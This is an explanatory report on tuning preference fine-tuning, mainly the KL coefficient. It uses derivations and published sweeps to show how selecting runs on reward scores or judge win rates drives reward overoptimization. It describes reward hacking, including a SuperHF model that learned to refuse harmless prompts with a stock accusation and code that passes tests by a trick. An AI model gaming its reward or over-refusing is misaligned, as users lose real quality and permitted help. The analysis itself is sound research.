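# Tuning preference fine-tuning against reward scores and judge win rates

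## What is tuned, and by which scores

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training a chatbot or other language-model assistant. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, collect judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train the model to make the better kind of answer more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places preference fine-tuning alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. Lambert credits it mainly with the style of a model's answers and with qualities that people recognize but find hard to quantify.

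Training still needs a number, so developers use a score that stands in for what people want. They also need one to choose the training settings, which control how strongly training pushes the model, how long it runs, and how large its steps are. Having people rate dozens of trial models takes time and money, so developers usually choose the settings by an automated score. Sometimes they use the same score that training maximizes, a practice with a flaw that can be shown in theory, without training a model.

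### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for much later work. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Further training starts from the resulting supervised model, which also serves as the fixed reference model that developers use to measure how far training has moved the model.

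The contractors then ranked answers, between four and nine for each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual way of fitting one assumes that a person choosing between two answers picks the better one with a probability that depends on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

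P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l the other, the loss for that pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scored answer. The loss depends only on score differences, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary; OpenAI shifted it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

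In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL distance is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model assigns more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near text where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

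For a given reward the best possible model has an exact formula:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from one fact, that a KL distance is never negative. For any candidate model q, a line of algebra gives

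E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π_β)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β · log Z does not depend on q, so the objective is largest when the final term is zero, which happens only when q equals π_β. Dymetman remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered this result, which physicists and control theorists already had in their own forms.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields

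−log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the old loss with the trained model's own log-probabilities in place of a reward model's score. A developer can minimize it directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint remains implicitly through the reference model, and β still sets its strength. But plain DPO produces no reward model score for ranking finished runs, so the developer usually has to choose among them using another measure.

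### What each setting does

β is the price of distance. With a large β the model stays close to the reference; with a small one the score dominates. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two ends of the range. As β grows without limit the best policy is the reference model itself, and as β falls to zero it is plain reward maximization over the answers that the reference model can produce. (That paper, like several others, writes β for the inverse, so that its large values mean strong optimization.) Values of β do not carry over from one project to another. The formula contains only the ratio r/β, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. InstructGPT's setting of 0.02 therefore means little apart from the reward model that went with it.

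The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each update, and the number of steps determines how many updates there are. InstructGPT's runs used 256,000 episodes, each one answer to one prompt, in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds. Neither setting appears in the formula for π_β, because the formula describes the result of perfect optimization, which real runs don't reach. A run that moves slowly or ends early tends to stay nearer the reference model, so both settings, like β, can limit how far the model moves from it. A higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, according to Lambert in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, but the model may need more steps to reach that distance.

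A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and temperature controls how random the draws are. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. The rollout temperature applies to the answers a model writes during training, so it affects which answers the reward model scores. InstructGPT used a rollout temperature of 1. DPO on a fixed dataset has no rollouts, so it doesn't have this setting.

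Decoding temperature is set after training and changes no weights, but it can change which model wins a comparison. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. At temperature 0, the DPO model won about 61% of the time and the PPO model 57%, which was PPO's best result at any temperature. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the base model's level. Choosing the best temperature for each method by its win rate, as this comparison did, is a small amount of tuning on the judge's verdicts.

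### A sweep, step by step

Developers don't know good values for these settings in advance, so they run a sweep, in which they train many copies of the model with different settings and keep the one with the best selection score. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, gives a simple example in its tutorial *RLHF*. The tutorial uses trlX, an open-source RLHF library from the research group CarperAI, to train a model to write film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment model supplies the reward.

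The user first defines a search space, which in the tutorial covers three settings: a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.01, an initial KL coefficient between 0 and 0.2, and a weight between 0.5 and 2 for the value function, an auxiliary part of PPO that predicts reward. The user then sets `mode` to "max" and `metric` to "mean_reward", so that the search favors the highest mean reward, and chooses random search with 32 samples.

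A program called Ray Tune then draws 32 random combinations of settings, trains a model with each, and logs the mean reward during training. After the trials, the software reports the best configuration and charts which settings best predicted the metric. In the tutorial's sweep, the learning rate mattered most, with lower rates earning more reward. Weights & Biases recommends Bayesian search instead of random search, paired with a scheduler that stops trials unlikely to reach a good reward. The reward then determines which trials are stopped early as well as which configuration is chosen.

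Only mean reward affects the outcome in this configuration. No person reads the reviews, no second model scores them, and KL distance does not count against a run. The range for the KL coefficient starts at 0, which removes the penalty entirely. Relying on reward alone may do little harm in a demonstration that aims only to produce cheerful film reviews, but using the same configuration for a general assistant would assume much more about how well the reward measures quality.

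### Why the training reward cannot choose β

Suppose that training works perfectly, so that every run ends at π_β for its own β. It is convenient to write t = 1/β for the strength of optimization and to look at a single prompt. When t rises slightly, the probability of each answer changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − E[r]): answers that score above the current average gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over all answers gives the change in expected reward,

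dE[r]/dt = E[r²] − (E[r])² = Var(r) ≥ 0

Unless every answer the model might give has the same score, the variance is positive and stronger optimization raises expected reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives the same expression by taking the second derivative of log Z, and shows that the KL distance also grows, at the rate t · Var(r). *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the KL result again for reinforcement learning with a learned scoring function. Dividing the growth rate of reward by that of KL distance shows that each further unit of KL distance adds β units of reward. This gain shrinks as β does, but it stays positive.

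A sweep over β that keeps the run with the highest mean reward will therefore keep the smallest β in its range, so the developer unknowingly chooses β by setting the range. This happens with any reward model that doesn't give every answer the same score, regardless of what people think of the answers.

Two obvious repairs fail. The first is to measure the reward on prompts the model has not seen. That guards against overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples, but the inequality above holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds on average over new prompts. Lambert's chapter distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization, in which the model really does improve at the proxy objective and the metric is at fault.

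The other fix is to subtract the KL penalty from the selection score. If each run is penalized using its own β, the best attainable score is β · log Z. The derivative of this score with respect to β is minus the KL distance, so the smallest β again scores highest. If every run is penalized using the same coefficient β₀, the sweep returns the run trained with β₀, because that run was trained to maximize the same score, so β₀ still has to be chosen beforehand.

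Rafailov and colleagues warn that slightly higher reward at a much higher KL distance is "not necessarily desirable". In their sentiment experiment, they trained 22 models at various strengths and plotted reward against KL distance instead of ranking the runs by reward. This kind of plot shows which algorithm gets more reward at the same distance, but not which distance to choose, since each β gives the best trade-off at its own distance.

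Sweeps do not always select the smallest coefficient. Training with a weak penalty may become unstable, runs may end before they converge, and in a search over several settings at once, a good learning rate can make up for a large β. But a moderate coefficient selected for these reasons marks where the optimizer broke down or ran out of steps. It is not evidence that people would have chosen the same value.

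### An example with three answers

A small example with invented numbers shows the divergence. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: one adequate, one better, and one bizarre. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.298 and 0.002. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 4, but people would value them at 1, 2 and −1. The reward model's scores are therefore correct for the first two answers and far too high for the rare third one.

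At β = 1 the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e, e² and e⁴. The products are about 1.90, 2.20 and 0.11, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 45%, 52% and 3%. The expected proxy score is then 1.60 and the expected human value 1.47. The same calculation at other strengths gives the following.

| β | Probability of the third answer | KL distance | Expected proxy score | Expected human value |
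|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference model) | 0.2% | 0 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.16 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 21.8% | 1.18 | 2.25 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 6.14 | 3.99 | −0.98 |

A sweep that maximizes the proxy score selects β = 0.2, which produces a model that gives the worst answer almost every time, whereas people would choose β = 1. Both columns rise as β falls to 1, so a developer who tried only the settings in the first three rows would have had good reason to trust the reward.

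By the same calculation as before, expected human value changes with t at a rate equal to the covariance between human value and proxy score under the current model. While most of the probability is on the first two answers, which the reward model orders correctly, this covariance is positive and expected human value rises. Once the third answer has enough probability, at a β of about 0.85 in this example, the covariance turns negative and expected human value starts to fall.

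An ordinary test of the reward model would hardly have revealed the problem. Among pairs of different answers drawn from the reference model, fewer than one in a hundred include the third answer, so the reward model would match people's preferences on about 99% of the pairs. Optimization then moves the trained model toward answers that the test rarely included.

The proxy column also doesn't show how bad the error is. If people had valued the third answer at 3 instead of −1, every entry in that column would be the same, but the smallest β would have been the best choice for people as well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economist's analysis of when to build preferences into training, covers both cases in general form. If the reward equals the true acceptability of an answer, tilting the model towards it never lowers welfare, however strong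 the tilt. If the reward mixes acceptability with some spurious feature, a smaller KL weight amplifies that feature's influence, which may come to dominate. Gans therefore recommends a larger weight as the cautious choice when the reward is in doubt. Selecting on reward is sound if the reward model is right, but the sweep never tests whether it is.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, named this family of problems "objective mismatch", borrowing the term from model-based reinforcement learning. There an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, but the model that predicts best need not lead to the best decisions. A similar mismatch can arise in RLHF between the reward model, the training of the policy, and the evaluations that people apply to the result. Each is scored separately, and a better score on one does not guarantee a better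 score on the others.

They trace the mismatch to three causes. Reinforcement learning engineers commonly take rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. The available evaluations don't cover all the ways people use a chatbot. And developers assume that a reward model trained to classify preferences is also a suitable target for optimization, although its accuracy on held-out comparisons typically peaks between 60% and 75%, far below the 99% in the invented example.

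*The Alignment Ceiling* says that teams working with large models spend extra compute searching for "stable" training runs, in which the reward keeps rising, and that this search makes mismatch more likely. This bears directly on sweeps. The derivation above shows why it should happen, since selecting runs for rising reward also favors distance from the reference model. However, *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, and its curve of reward rising while downstream performance falls is an illustration. The size of the effect in any real system has to be measured by experiment.

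### Which score does the choosing

How much of this argument applies to a sweep depends on where its selection score comes from. When the score is the training reward, as in the trlX tutorial, the whole argument applies, and the sweep returns the strongest available setting unless noise or optimization failures interfere.

The proof does not apply to selection on a different automated score. A second score changes with t according to its covariance with the training reward, just as human value does, so it can rise and then fall, and a sweep can settle on a β inside its range. Whether a score counts as different depends on what the training maximized. OpenAI's team used reward-model scores to choose among its supervised models and to pick checkpoints for two comparison models fine-tuned on the public instruction datasets FLAN and T0. None of these models had trained on the reward, so the score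 added information that their training had not used. The supervised models' validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both the reward score and human ratings, and the team found that the reward score predicted human preference better than validation loss did. For the PPO models, which trained on that reward model, choosing by the same score would have been circular.

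The other common outside score comes from a judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. A judge has its own settings, including its prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 with two prompts to compare DPO summaries sampled at temperature 0.25 with PPO summaries sampled at temperature 0. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked which summary covered the important information better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. People preferred DPO 58% of the time. A developer would therefore have chosen PPO with the first prompt and DPO with the second. Rafailov and colleagues preferred the second because the first led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people do. If a reward model also favours length, a judge with the same bias offers little protection, because the covariance between the two scores stays positive where human value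 has already begun to fall.

Selecting by human ratings removes the stand-in for human preference from the selection step, even if training still uses it. InstructGPT's main metric was labellers' preferences on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and the labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Such ratings are slow to collect and noisy, and the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Ratings can also differ from what users need, and a quick rating may reward flattery. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the labellers had not written the prompts and had to infer from the text alone what the customer wanted.

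## Three sweeps of the KL coefficient, scored three ways

OpenAI used human ratings to choose the KL coefficient, β, for InstructGPT, despite the cost. Over the next two years, two other groups swept the same coefficient. A group based mainly at Stanford University scored its runs with a reward model, and the Allen Institute for AI scored its runs on benchmarks, some judged by GPT-4. The projects used different models, data and software, so this is not a controlled comparison. But all three tried small values of β, where in theory the reward keeps rising while the value to people may fall, and the three kinds of score gave quite different results there.

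### People rate InstructGPT

OpenAI's labellers gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality, a format known as a Likert scale. An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* plots these ratings for models trained with different values of β. Ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and the best values lay around 0.01 and 0.02. OpenAI used 0.02 for its final models. (The plot's caption refers to the result at 0 as a "reward value", but the accompanying text describes the scores as human ratings.)

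People therefore preferred a coefficient inside the range, as they would in the example with three answers. The rating at 0 may be poor because the model earned a high reward with answers that people disliked, or because training broke down without a penalty and produced a model that was bad by any measure. We would need the reward scores of the same runs to tell which, but the plot shows only ratings.

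Reward and human ratings diverged more clearly on another setting, γ. PPO had made the models worse at some standard benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. To limit the damage, OpenAI mixed in updates, weighted by γ, that raise the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, a γ of 20 or more recovered the lost performance. Raising γ lowered the reward on validation prompts, but the human ratings did not appear to depend on its exact value. OpenAI settled on 27.8. Choosing γ by reward would have favoured low values, giving up reading comprehension for a gain that the labellers did not notice.

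A larger β could not replace the pretraining mix. When OpenAI turned the mix off and raised β as high as 2, a hundred times the default, the benchmark losses remained and the validation reward fell significantly. OpenAI measured KL distance from the original GPT-3 in this test, so even a strong pull towards that model did not preserve its abilities. One reason may be that training computes the penalty on the model's answers to customers' prompts, which reveal little about how it handles a reading-comprehension test.

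OpenAI also used human ratings to choose the learning rate. For the 1.3B and 6B models, it tried rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. Without the pretraining mix, every run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Adding the mix made the results less sensitive to the rate. For the 175B model, OpenAI was able to try only two rates. It then chose the checkpoints with the highest Likert scores as its final models. It also used human evaluations to choose the batch size from five candidates between 64 and 1,024.

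OpenAI also considered factors other than the labellers' judgments. A minibatch size of 32 did slightly better than 64, but OpenAI used 64 because it made better use of the hardware. When OpenAI doubled the length of the runs on the smallest model, scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, which was a reason against longer training.

### A held-out reward model and an unstable optimizer

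In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler replacement for PPO and needed a well-tuned PPO baseline to compare it with. In their method, also called SuperHF, the language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on it by ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Both methods started from versions of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta.

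Mukobi and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a 1.3B reward model on each half, so that they would not score models with the same reward used to train them. One reward model supplied the training reward and the other scored the results. This guards against quirks that a reward model picks up from its particular sample of comparisons, but less so against errors that both share, and the two tended to score the same answer similarly. On average, the reward models agreed with the human choice in 67% of held-out comparisons.

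The PPO baseline sweep covered ten values of the KL coefficient. Each score below is the held-out reward model's average over 400 answers from the last 50 batches of a run, and higher is better.

| KL coefficient | Held-out reward score | Points below the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | best |
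| 0.25 | −2.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | 0.28 |

The run with a KL coefficient of 0 scored worst. If every run had reached its ideal solution, that run would have had the highest training reward, and the second reward model is so similar to the first that it would probably have shown much the same pattern. LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning averaged −2.73 on a separate set of test prompts, so the runs with coefficients up to 0.1 seem to have gained nothing from training.

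The group attributes the low scores to unstable training. PPO approaches the ideal solution in noisy steps, because each update relies on a batch of sampled answers and on the value function's predictions of their reward. If the model changes quickly, those predictions can become inaccurate, and the next update can then push the model in a poor direction. The KL penalty probably helps by slowing these changes and pulling the model back towards sensible text. Across the group's hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of PPO runs diverged and only 15% ended with more reward than they began with, compared with 85% of SuperHF runs. Getting acceptable results from PPO took many months and hundreds of runs.

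So the 0.2 reflects PPO as much as the reward model. The sweep also favored 0.2, because the group kept all the other settings at the values from its best PPO run, which used that coefficient. A run at 0.05 might have done better with a lower learning rate.

The position of the peak is also uncertain. Scores of individual answers from the group's PPO model have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an average over 400 answers has a standard error of roughly 0.09. The gap in average score between coefficients of 0.2 and 0.25 is less than two standard errors of the difference, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The gap between 0.1 and 0.2 is far too large to be explained by sampling error in the answers. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, also varied the KL coefficient, for PPO and for their own algorithm, using models with a billion parameters.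 Their reward curves, plotted against KL distance, went up and down instead of rising steadily, which they attributed to statistical noise in training.

SuperHF trained stably, and with it the theoretical pattern did appear. Of two runs that differed only in the KL penalty, the one with a coefficient of 0 earned more reward, but its answers to different prompts became nearly alike. The group measured this with METEOR, a score for the overlap between two texts that researchers normally use to grade translations. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower and the answers stayed about as varied as those of the original LLaMA. (SuperHF measures KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one, so the formula for π_β does not apply exactly.)

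After SuperHF training at coefficient 0, the model gave a stock refusal even to some harmless prompts. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied "This conversation cannot continue" and accused the user of violating community standards. It gave the same answer, or a close variant, to almost every prompt from a dataset of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Two-fifths of the training data came from collections with many inappropriate requests, for which a refusal is often the best answer. The reward model probably scored the stock refusal highly enough on those prompts for the language model to use it on others too.

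With nearly the same reward model, the reward score was highest at a coefficient of 0.2 for PPO and, in the two-run comparison, at 0 for SuperHF. A developer who saw only the PPO sweep might have trusted the reward model to find a moderate coefficient, but the results with SuperHF, the more reliable optimizer, showed the problem with doing so.

Even the moderate coefficient did not bring better results when GPT-4 was the judge. The group had GPT-4 compare answers from eight models and used the results to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. PPO had greatly raised the reward of an instruction-tuned LLaMA, but both PPO models fell in these ratings, and Mukobi and colleagues suggest that they may have overoptimized. GPT-4's verdicts were not entirely consistent, however. In one cycle, a model fine-tuned on preferred answers lost to Alpaca, Alpaca lost to the best SuperHF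 model, and that model lost to the first. No people rated the answers, so it is unclear from this study whether GPT-4 or the reward model was closer to human opinion.

### Benchmarks that disagree about β

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, the Allen Institute's 13B model, in many configurations and evaluated it on 11 automated benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. For PPO they used 13B and 70B reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons annotated by GPT-4. In pilot experiments they tried KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05.

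The best β depended on the reward model. With the 13B reward model, overall performance fell sharply as β shrank. With the 70B reward model, it fell less and peaked at a smaller β. Ivison and colleagues therefore used 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones. They connect this with earlier evidence that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize. In the three-answer example, a better reward model overrates fewer of the rare, bad answers, so the trained model can move further from the reference before human value starts to fall.

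If β stays the same after an upgrade to the reward model, it may be too high and keep the trained model too close to the reference model. After a switch to a smaller reward model to save computing costs, the old β may be too low and let the trained model drift too far, and this won't be visible in the training reward.

The best value also depended on the benchmark. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, was highest at the lowest β in the comparison. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell significantly. The team attributes the high win rate to the reward models having learned from GPT-4's preferences, so that optimizing harder against them also produced answers that GPT-4 preferred. Although the judge was a separate model from the reward model, it was a poor check on errors that came from those preferences.

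The final PPO runs illustrate how much the choice of benchmark can matter. The team trained reward models on UltraFeedback and on a larger mixture of preference datasets.

| Reward model | β | GSM8K accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 0.05 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 0.0325 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
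| 70B, mixture | 0.0325 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

A developer who chose by AlpacaEval 2 would take the model in the last row, which has the highest win rate by about five points. The model above it scores 6.5 points higher at mathematics and one point higher on average. Both used the same β, so the coefficient does not explain the difference. The two UltraFeedback rows differ in both β and reward model size, and both may have contributed to the improvement from one to the other.

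Longer training produced the same disagreement. The team continued one run, with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, for three passes through the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving throughout. The GSM8K score peaked after one pass, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions such as those about format, peaked after half a pass. Ivison and colleagues caution against evaluating models only on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge.

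Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the influence of any single one, but the weights become part of the selection rule. The team averaged within six categories and then across them, so the two versions of AlpacaEval together contributed one ninth of the total. A developer who cared mainly about conversation would have weighted them more heavily and chosen a lower β. The study did not ask people to rate the models, and a fall in mathematics scores does not prove that users would like a model less. But the study does show that choosing β by the judge's win rates alone would have weakened abilities that the team wanted to keep.

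The paper cites OpenAI's benchmark experiment as evidence that tuning β can partly control such losses. OpenAI was less optimistic about the result, because increasing β a hundredfold had not eliminated the losses.

### Why a coefficient does not carry over

The three PPO projects chose KL coefficients of 0.02, 0.2, and either 0.05 or 0.0325. For DPO, the Allen Institute's team tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01, a fifth of its usual PPO value, even though much of the data was the same. These values differ mostly because the coefficient multiplies different quantities, rather than because the projects disagree about how closely a model should stay to its reference.

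The scale of the reward is one such difference, because the formula contains the ratio r/β. Even among reward models trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss, those that make more confident predictions spread their scores more widely, and some software rescales the scores. Rescaling the reward before subtracting the KL penalty changes the effective β, while rescaling the combined total keeps the balance between the two the same. Ivison and colleagues left their rewards unnormalized and found PPO "quite robust" to reward models with different output ranges, so the effect can be modest within a single project.

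How the software adds up the penalty can matter much more. Suppose a trained model's KL distance from the reference grows by 0.01 with each token. An answer of 64 tokens, the limit in SuperHF's default runs, would have a KL distance of 0.64, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a distance of 10. Each answer still gets a single reward score, but at the same β the penalty on the longer one is about 16 times as large, so a coefficient that suits short answers may be far too high for long ones.

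PPO usually applies the penalty token by token, while some other algorithms apply it to the whole answer. Brown and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent when training does not discount later rewards, because the expected sum of the token-level distances equals the distance for the complete answer. Neither OpenAI nor the Allen Institute's team used discounting. The equivalence fails if an implementation averages over tokens instead of summing. For a 1,000-token answer, averaging makes the penalty a thousand times weaker at the same β.

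Papers also measure KL divergence from different reference models. InstructGPT normally penalized divergence from the supervised model, but its test with β up to 2 used the original GPT-3. SuperHF and its PPO baseline measured divergence in opposite directions, so their coefficients of 0.35 and 0.2 are not comparable. Some recipes also change β during training. Mukobi and colleagues started from published settings that lowered it from 0.2 to 0.1, but they held it at 0.2 throughout.

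Much of this confusion would go away if reports gave the KL distance that a model actually reached, along with the reference model, the direction of the divergence and the typical length of an answer. The right distance would still depend on the quality of the reward model, as the Allen Institute's sweep showed.

### When a program checks the answer

Some open recipes now include a stage in which a program scores the model's answers, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the successor to the Allen Institute's Tülu 2, named this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The stage follows preference fine-tuning and keeps the earlier objective, including the β · KL term, but replaces the reward model's score with the program's score. The paper reports targeted gains on benchmarks such as GSM8K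 and maintained performance on other tasks.

A reliable checker changes the argument about β. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) sets out the ideal solution for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the same formula as before, and with only two possible rewards it becomes very simple. If the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p₀, the ideal trained model does so with probability p, where

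p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β) · p₀/(1 − p₀)

The odds of a correct answer are multiplied by exp(1/β), and the correct answers keep their probabilities relative to one another. If the reference model gets a question right 20% of the time, the ideal success rate is about 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and above 99.9% at β = 0.1. A smaller coefficient always scores better, just as with a reward model, but here a higher score means more correct answers.

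The KL distance also has a ceiling. As β approaches 0, the ideal model becomes the reference model restricted to its correct answers, at a distance of log(1/p₀), or about 1.6 in this example. With a flawed reward model, the tuned model in the same limit concentrates on the answers the reward model scores highest, however rare or strange they are. The ideal model can also give strange correct answers, but no more often, relative to other correct answers, than the reference model did.

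At the coefficients common in preference fine-tuning, the penalty hardly affects the ideal success rate. With β = 0.05, a question that the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts would have an ideal success rate above 99%. Real training does not reach that rate, because a model that almost never finds a correct answer has almost no successes to learn from. If scores differ across values of β in an RLVR sweep, the differences are therefore more likely to come from how training went than from the ideal solution, and the checker's score mainly identifies the run that trained well.

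This gives developers a reason to drop the penalty. But when β is exactly 0, every distribution over correct answers earns the maximum reward, including one that repeats a single solution in a single style. Any positive β, however small, favours the varied set of correct answers that the reference model would have given.

Recent papers still describe the KL penalty as normal practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, reports that most RLVR systems, including DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, use standard KL regularization. These systems train with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and so needs no value function. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as "commonly added" to RLVR training.

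It can be hard to tell whether a recipe has removed the KL penalty. *Trust, But Verify* (2025), which combines RLVR with training a model to check its own answers, reports disabling the "KL penalty loss" but also lists a KL coefficient of 0.01. These settings may be compatible, because software can apply the penalty in two places. GRPO adds it as a separate term in the loss, while PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token. Disabling the loss term leaves the penalty on the reward in place, so a recipe that lists "no KL loss" may still penalize the model for moving away from its reference.

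The argument for a very small β depends on how reliable the checker is. A program that compares final answers accepts a correct number reached by faulty reasoning, and a program that runs tests accepts code that passes them by a trick. Strong optimization will favour such answers if they are easier to produce than sound ones. Most requests to a general assistant, such as those for advice or a summary, have no answer that a program can check. For those, developers still have to choose β with a reward model, a judge or human raters.

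## Experiments with a simulated human

OpenAI's human ratings were enough to choose a coefficient for InstructGPT, but they cover only a few settings. Finding the point where human ratings start to fall, and how it depends on the reward model, would take ratings of answers from hundreds of checkpoints. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), also at OpenAI, avoided that expense by using a reward model in place of the human raters. They kept InstructGPT's prompts and general set-up. Simulated ratings cost almost nothing, so they could score every model at every stage and draw whole curves.

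### A gold model and its proxies

InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the human, and the experiment treats its score, called the gold score, as the true quality of an answer. A supervised model writes two answers to each prompt, and this reward model labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, using only each proxy's score, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

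They shifted every scale so that the starting model averages 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting model's average.

The experiment compares two ways of optimizing, PPO and best-of-N. Nearly all the PPO runs have the KL penalty switched off. Best-of-N draws N answers from the unchanged starting model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The answers it keeps still differ in distribution from the ones it draws, by a KL distance of log N − (N − 1)/N, which depends only on N and is about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

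### Two curves

In both cases the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two short formulas fit the gold curves. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance,

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The paper calls them α and β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient. A larger a makes the early gain steeper, and a larger b makes the gain wear off sooner. The square root appears because the KL distance grows roughly with the square of a small change in the model, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance.

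Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000, a KL distance of about 10. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was less demanding, because they had already seen the full curves when they chose it. That formula also cannot be right at the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

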